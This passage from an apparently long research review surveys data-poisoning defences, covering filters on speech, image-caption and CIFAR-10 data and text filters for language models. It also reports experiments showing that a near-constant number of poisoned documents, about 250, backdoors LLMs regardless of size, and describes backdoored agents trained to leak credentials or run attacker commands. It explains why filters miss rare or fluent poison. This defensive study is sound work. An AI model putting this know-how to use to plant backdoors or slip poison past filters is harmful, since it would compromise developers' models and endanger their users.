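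The poison made up 6% of the whole dataset, but all of it was labelled "left". Only 3,577 clean recordings had that label, so 60% of the recordings labelled "left" were poisoned. For a filter that works label by label, ε is then above one half, which the theorems about means don't cover. The authors also suggest that the earlier defences reach their limits when the proportion of poison is high.

Their own filter compares each label with the recording's content. It computes representations without using the labels, groups them into 1,000 clusters and discards every recording whose label differs from the most common one in its cluster. A poisoned recording tends to land among correctly labelled recordings of the same word, so its false label differs from theirs. After a second round of clustering, the filter had removed 99.7% of the poison and 5.5% of the clean data. About 15 poisoned recordings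 remained, and attack success fell to 0.25%, the same as with a perfect filter. The filter relies on the poison being mislabelled, so it offers no obvious protection against correctly labelled poison.

Another version of the filter removed recordings from only the most suspicious class, to save clean data. This cut the clean data lost from 5.5% to 0.26% without leaving more poison, but attack success rose to 5.2%. When the attacker poisoned a smaller source class, this version cleaned the wrong class, so all the poison stayed and the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time.

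### Rare poison among images and captions

A much smaller share of poison can be effective in web-scale datasets of images and captions, which have no class labels. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, trained models on 2.3 million image–caption pairs to give matching images and captions similar representations. Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs, or about 230, made one trigger work every time.

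A variance test is unlikely to find so few points, so Huang and colleagues used a local outlier score instead. For each image, they measured the distance to its 16th nearest neighbour in a random batch of 2,048 examples, then compared this distance with the same measurement for the neighbours. A batch contains only 0.2 poisoned examples on average, so the neighbours of a poisoned image are nearly all clean and lie unusually far away.

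Poison is easier to detect here when it is rare. When the share of poison rose to 10%, poisoned images had one another as neighbours and looked normal. The probability that a poisoned image scored higher than a clean one fell from over 99% to 65%. Using the 256th neighbour instead of the 16th raised it to over 99.9%.

After the 10% of pairs with the highest scores were removed and the model was retrained from scratch, the success rate of seven of the nine attacks dropped from between 67% and 100% to below 1%. Removing 1% of the data was enough for the simplest trigger, a small patch, while other triggers required 5–10%. Of the two remaining attacks, one used a colour filter as its trigger and still succeeded 9.6% of the time after 10% was removed, and the other combined three triggers with different targets and succeeded 15.0% of the time. Adding a second training objective during retraining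 reduced both rates to 0.3% or less, so part of the protection came from the training method.

Huang and colleagues don't report how much poison remained, but their detection rates allow a rough estimate. For one attack with unaltered captions, catching 95% of the poison would have required flagging 11.5% of the clean pairs. Removing 10% of the data must therefore have left more than 5% of the roughly 1,600 poisoned pairs, or at least 80, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to zero. For the colour-filter attack, catching 95% of the poison required flagging only 0.3% of the clean pairs. Removing 10% of the data therefore left at most 5% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded almost 10% of the time.

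The share of clean data lost also depends on the network and the score. With one trigger and a ResNet-50 image encoder, the paper's main score flagged 0.03% of clean pairs when set to catch 95% of the poison. With a vision transformer, it flagged 72% of clean pairs at the same catch rate. A simpler score, the distance to the nearest neighbours, flagged only 0.07% on that transformer. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't make this comparison.

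Removing a tenth of the data hardly changed accuracy, partly because some of the discarded pairs were useless. The highest-scoring images in the original dataset included placeholders reading "this image is no longer available" and 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. A trigger reconstructed from the cake pictures made a model give their caption to 92% of unrelated test images. As far as anyone knows, no attacker had planted this trigger, so an experiment would count the cake pictures as clean data that the filter had wrongly removed.

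### Eleven attacks and nine defences

A defence can work better against some attacks than others. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues compared their CLIP-based defence with eight earlier ones, not all of them filters, on 11 attacks. The attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time on average without a defence, and the averages with the earlier defences ranged from 20% to 46%.

These averages combine near-total successes with near-total failures. One defence, with an average attack success rate of 44%, reduced six of the 11 attacks to about 5% or less, while the other five still succeeded at least 81% of the time. Against every earlier defence, at least one attack still succeeded more than 87% of the time. Yet for every attack, at least one of the earlier defences brought the success rate below 7%. A defender who didn't know which attack to expect could easily have chosen a defence that failed against it.

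Attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time on average against the CLIP-based defence, but filtering alone doesn't account for this. The defence separates the data into likely clean, likely poisoned and uncertain examples, then fine-tunes the backdoored network to keep its behaviour on the first group and unlearn the attacker's labels on the second. After fine-tuning on the likely clean examples alone, attacks still succeeded 86% of the time on average. Removing poison from the data doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor that a network has already learned, which is why Tran and colleagues retrained from scratch.

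The defence also depends on how well CLIP recognises the images. In a test on 17 datasets, one attack still succeeded every time on pictures of house numbers. CLIP classified only 13% of those pictures correctly, little better than guessing among ten digits.

### The results side by side

The table below combines results from Tran and colleagues (the first two rows), Saha and colleagues (the third), the speech study, Huang and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues (the last two).

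| Data and defence | Poisoned examples | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, spectral filter, 18 runs | 250 | 77–100% | not reported (about 7% by the algorithm) | 74–99.8% | 0–8.3% |
| CIFAR-10, spectral filter, 18 runs | 500 | 98.6–100% | not reported (about 14% by the algorithm) | 90–99.9% | 0–8.2% |
| ImageNet pairs, spectral filter, 10 runs | 100 | 0–55% | 10–17% | 56% on average | not reported |
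| Speech, random removal | 5,407 | 30% | 30% | 99.75% | 99.5% |
| Speech, spectral filter | 5,407 | 70% | 43% | 99.75% | 99.5% |
| Speech, label clustering | 5,407 | 99.7% | 5.5% | 99.75% | 0.25% |
| Speech, label clustering, one class only | 5,407 | 99.7% | 0.26% | 99.75% | 5.2% |
| Images and captions, patch trigger | about 230 | not reported | about 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Images and captions, colour-filter trigger | about 2,300 | not reported | about 10% | 78.7% | 9.6% |
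| Images and captions, three triggers | about 2,300 | not reported | about 10% | 74.7% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10, eight earlier defences, 11 attacks | 5% of the data in most attacks | not reported | not reported | 97.2% on average | 20–46% on average |
| CIFAR-10, CLIP-based defence, 11 attacks | 5% of the data in most attacks | not reported | not reported | 97.2% on average | 0.2% on average |

Networks trained on clean data also misclassified the marked car images behind the first two rows about 7–8% of the time, so the 8% figures in those rows aren't signs of a surviving backdoor.

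The share of poison removed does not reliably predict attack success. In the worst CIFAR-10 run, filtering removed 77% of the poison, and the attack then succeeded 2.0% of the time. The spectral filter on speech removed 70%, but the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. One difference is that 57 poisoned examples remained in the CIFAR-10 run and about 1,600 in the speech run. But the number left doesn't fully explain attack success either, because the two label-clustering filters removed the same percentage of poison and the attack success rates differed by a factor of 20.

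### Attackers who know the filter

The theorems about means hold even against an attacker who knows the filter, but an experiment measures only how the filter performs against the attacks tested. None of the 18 CIFAR-10 backdoors survived filtering. If they were a random sample from some population of attacks, we could be 95% confident that the filter fails on less than about 15% of that population, but an attacker doesn't choose at random and needs only one attack that works.

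A filter's success against one type of attack can be poor evidence that it will stop another. In the hidden-trigger test, Saha and colleagues used poison designed mainly to get past human inspection, and it also got past the spectral filter.

Some researchers also run adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows the defence and tries to evade it. Huang and colleagues gave their attacker more control over training than a data poisoner would have, and detection remained nearly perfect. Xu and colleagues' defence also withstood its adaptive tests. These results make the defences more credible, but both defences' designers chose the attacks themselves, and a better attack may exist. In the work on spam classifiers described earlier, Koh and colleagues showed that poison built with a set of defences in mind can defeat all of them.

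### Filtering text for language models

Tests on text have been less encouraging. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tests a filter that discards the fine-tuning examples with the highest training loss. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000, discarding half of the data removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random. The roughly 52 poisoned examples left could still matter, because *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that an attack's success depends mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples, in fine-tuning as well as pretraining.

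In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that none of 11 data-level defences, including spectral filtering of text representations, reliably stopped their attack on fine-tuning data. By default, every example in their datasets was poisoned, so the result doesn't contradict theorems that assume only a small fraction ε of the data is poisoned.

Developers of large language models already filter web text for quality before pretraining, and this might remove some poison by accident. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compares how often poisoned texts and their clean counterparts survive such filters. For three published attacks, the survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned text survived more often. Adding a rare-word trigger to product reviews lowered survival by 3.4 points under a series of individual filters. The entire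 drop came from a perplexity filter, which removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. The published pipelines tested in the paper don't include such a filter.

A learned quality classifier was no better at recognising bad content. It rated 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a project that feeds corrupted text to web crawlers, as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. These filters judge surface quality, so fluent poison can score well.

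### When there are too few examples

A filter can also fail because the defender has too little data. The theorems assume many more examples than dimensions, but a class may contain only a few hundred examples whose representations have just as many dimensions. Anderson and Phillips (2025) tested robust estimators of the mean under these conditions in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*.

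One test used 500 points in 500 dimensions, with 10% contamination and clean data drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 in each dimension. The plain average was 2.5 units from the true mean. A standard spectral filter was off by 13.5 units, and a more elaborate filter that scores points along many directions at once was off by 20.8. With 200 points, the errors were 2.7, 17.1 and 20.9. A single clean point typically lies 22.4 units from the mean, so the second filter did little better than picking a clean point at random.

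The filters failed because their variance cap was too low to allow for sampling noise. For 10% contamination, both used a cap of about 1.7, but with as many points as dimensions, chance alone raises the largest sample variance of clean Gaussian data to about 4. The filters therefore treated clean data as contaminated and kept removing points.

Anderson and Phillips fixed this by changing the cap to (1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)², where n is the number of points and d the number of dimensions. For n = d = 500, the cap is about 6. The errors of the two filters dropped to 1.07 and 1.04, almost exactly the error expected from averaging the clean points alone. With 200 points, the corrected filters had errors of about 1.7, which again matches the error of the clean average. The correction hardly matters when data are plentiful. For the running example, with 10,000 points and 500 dimensions, the new cap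 would be 1.75.

The higher cap also lets poisoned points remain farther from the clean mean. Ignoring chance variation, 50 poisoned points stacked at one spot among 500 could remain up to 7.5 units away under a cap of 6, compared with 3.0 units under the original cap. With so few points, a stricter filter would risk removing clean data.

When the attacker only deleted clean points, none of the estimators, including the corrected filters, did better than the plain average, because there were no outliers to remove.

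Both filters also need to know the clean variance. When it was unknown, Anderson and Phillips estimated it from the contaminated data and rescaled the points before filtering. They warn that underestimating the variance may do more harm than overestimating it, because with too low an estimate even clean data can exceed the cap, and the filter keeps removing points. The clean variance of a network's representations is also unknown, so a defender who filters them has the same problem.

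## How few remaining poisoned examples are enough in experiments

Removing 99% of the poisoned examples does not protect a model if the remaining 1% are enough to install the backdoor. Experiments on language models suggest that the number needed depends strongly on the behaviour the attacker wants and only weakly on the amount of clean data.

### 250 documents at every model size

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. The training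 sets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while attacks with 100 documents never succeeded. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

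Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which may have offset the extra clean data. The runs with half and double the data avoid this problem because they hold model size fixed, but they cover only a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Using a formula fitted to these runs, they estimated that 80% success requires about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset and 34 in the larger, but they caution that other formulas could fit equally well. In a similar test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a backdoor that switched the model's answers to German passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000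 or 100,000 examples.

### What changes the number

The threshold depends on how the model is trained. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Packing the poisoned examples into a few training batches also raised the number, perhaps because the model needs a minimum number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. A partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model given only poisoned examples needed about four batches, or 4,000 examples, to learn to switch to German.

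The researchers tested only a few simple behaviours, and later work suggests that complex ones can need more poison. Hu and colleagues tried to make a command-line agent run an attacker's command, and found that 250 poisoned documents had no effect at any of three model sizes. With 50,000 documents and a rare-string trigger, the attack worked on 0.6% of prompts in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. These were single runs on training sets of different sizes, so chance may explain part of the variation. The 92.7% success rate mentioned at the start took about 500,000 documents.

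*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found a threshold between these extremes by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter agent to leak the user's credentials when the system date reached a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, the agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, but it commonly did from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random seed, so a defender can't treat a count just below the threshold as safe. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold in this study, from 795 to 3,181 examples.

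The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can vary widely with its goal, even within one task. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that 100 poisoned examples gave at least 99% success in some attack scenarios, while others stayed below 8% at twice the poisoning rate.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and received an obsolete 19th-century name. These examples had little effect on their own, but after the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern bird names and other users, one model answered 77.3% of unrelated questions from "Michael" in a 19th-century persona. They propose that the model learns from the clean examples that the unusual behaviour goes with the name, whereas the poison alone doesn't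 distinguish the name from the task. With only 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same total size, the rate was 7.7%.

Damage to ordinary performance follows the poisoned share of the data more closely. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled fraction ε of the pretraining data and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately a power of ε.

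### Success against the number left in image models

A few dozen images can be enough to poison an image classifier. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that 75 mislabelled images, or 0.15% of CIFAR-10, made a standard backdoor very effective. In *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023), an attack on face recognition still succeeded 95.4% of the time after the researchers cut the number of poisoned images in the 4,921-image training set from 59 to 30.

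The experiments also give no single safe number. With some of the triggers Tran and colleagues used, 250 poisoned images did not reach their standard of about 90% attack success, but 500 did. In the filtering run that left 57 poisoned images, the backdoor no longer worked.

Most of these experiments vary how much poison the attacker adds, not how much a filter misses. The two can differ in effect because the examples that escape a filter aren't a random sample and may be unusually effective or ineffective. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly for one attack on a model of images and captions. Its filter removed 91% of the poison, yet the attack success rate was 94.0%, slightly higher than before filtering. In a separate control, removing only the poison that the filter had detected left a success rate of 79%, while removing all the poison reduced it to 1.6%.

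### Whether later training removes the backdoor

A filter could safely miss more poison if later training reliably erased the poison's effects. In the near-constant-number experiments, about 100 corrective examples cut the German backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But these examples taught the model to answer German questions in English, so they targeted the planted behaviour, which a real defender wouldn't know. The researchers say they did not test realistic safety training.

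Hu and colleagues did use a full sequence of clean post-training. Their strongest backdoor succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training and reinforcement learning hardly changed that. Backdoors were also stronger in larger models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend for a milder attack that biased models towards one of two brands. Instruction tuning reduced the bias in their 1.3-billion-parameter model from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6, and larger models generally kept less of it than smaller ones. The results may differ because ordinary training examples rarely contradict a behaviour as narrow as a command tied to a trigger, and because Hu and colleagues allowed 32 attempts per prompt.

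In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), further training on clean data modestly weakened an attack on a robot-control model. After 5,000 more steps, attack success fell from 86.4% to 73.4%. Part of that drop probably reflects a general loss of skill, since success on ordinary tasks also fell.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more active approach, in which the defender plants their own backdoor and then trains it out. This also removed the attacker's backdoors in 19 of 21 cases, although the defender didn't know their triggers. If the result holds for other attacks, filters would need to catch far fewer poisoned examples.

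### What a filter would have to achieve

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million documents, 1,000 of them poisoned, and 250 poisoned documents are enough to create a backdoor. A filter must leave at most 249 of them, which means removing more than three quarters. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents, it discards about 100,000 of them. Even if it catches all 1,000 poisoned documents, they make up only about 1% of what it removes.

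Losing 0.1% of a web corpus does little harm, so a developer could accept an even higher false-positive rate. The low share of poison among the removed documents matters more if people have to check them, or if the losses are concentrated in one kind of text. A hundred thousand documents could include most of the available text in a small language.

The share of poison a defender must remove is the harder requirement, because it rises with the number of documents the attacker plants. In the gibberish backdoor experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed to install the backdoor and 250 succeeded. The researchers tested no number in between, so a cautious defender would aim to leave at most 100.

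| Poisoned documents among 100 million | ε | Share to remove to leave fewer than 250 | Share to remove to leave at most 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0003% | 17% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 75.1% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 99.75% | 99.9% |

A high average removal rate doesn't guarantee that a filter meets these targets, because the filter can work well against some attacks and fail against others. If it removes all the poisoned examples from three attacks and none from a fourth attack of the same size, its average removal rate is 75%, but it gives no protection against the fourth attack.

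### Why a guarantee proportional to ε falls short

In this corpus, ε is 0.001%, or 1,000 documents. A theorem that limits the remaining poison to a constant times ε therefore allows all 1,000 to stay if the constant is at least 1, as it is for the textbook filter.

A smaller constant would help only up to a certain corpus size. A theorem guaranteeing that at most a fifth of the poison remained would allow up to 200 poisoned documents here, but up to 2,000 in a corpus ten times larger with the same ε. Since the number needed for a backdoor stays roughly constant, the fraction of poison allowed to remain would have to shrink in inverse proportion to corpus size.

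Such rare poison is also hard to detect from variance. Suppose representations have 500 dimensions and variance 1 in every direction. If 1,000 poisoned documents among 100 million all lie in one direction at the typical distance of 22.4, they raise the variance there by 0.00001 × 22.4² ≈ 0.005. Chance alone raises the largest sample variance by about 0.0045 in 100 million clean Gaussian points. Real representations have different variances in different directions, so a defender would have to know the clean variance to within half a percent to notice the excess. The poison would have to lie about 316 standard deviations out to reach a variance cap of 2. The lemma on spectral separability requires a larger gap, about 775 standard deviations.

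Dividing the corpus by topic could make the poison easier to detect. If all 1,000 poisoned documents fell into one group of 10,000 documents, they would make up 10% of it. But an attacker can spread them over many topics, as Hu and colleagues did with poison written in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all of the poison.

Filters that don't rely on variance can also fail when poison is rare. When Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate of one attack, their filter missed the poison at all four rates they tested below 5%.

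### Reports from real data pipelines

The developers of leading commercial models do not seem to have published figures on how much poisoned data their filters remove. The closest available measurement is by Graf and colleagues, who used the published filters of Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. They estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would end up in the training data, simulating the posts on stored copies of web pages to avoid harming real sites.

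About 3.4% of the pages the researchers sampled had comment sections. Text extraction kept the inserted comment in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. An attacker who wanted to insert 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

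The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages, which would be more than enough in the example with 1,000 poisoned documents. But they also removed 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments, so the high removal rate comes from discarding most pages with comments, whether or not they are poisoned. An attacker can make up for this by posting more. The estimate covers one open pipeline, and others may keep more or fewer of these pages.

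Nobody knows which documents in a real corpus are poisoned. A developer can report how many documents a filter removed and estimate how many of those were poisoned by checking a sample. Estimating how many poisoned documents the filter missed is much harder. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen documents that the filter kept and find no poison, they can be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of the kept documents are poisoned. In a corpus of 100 million, that could still be 300,000 documents. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 250 remain, they would have to check about 1.2 million documents without finding any poison, and be sure they would have recognised it.

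Developers could instead plant harmless test documents and count how many the filter misses. If they plant 300 and it removes them all, it probably misses less than 1% of documents of that kind, but an attacker may write a different kind.

A large number of removals doesn't prove there was an attack, either. When Li and colleagues ran their filter on datasets with no poison, it removed 5–10% of the examples in each single-source dataset and 20% of those in a mixed one.
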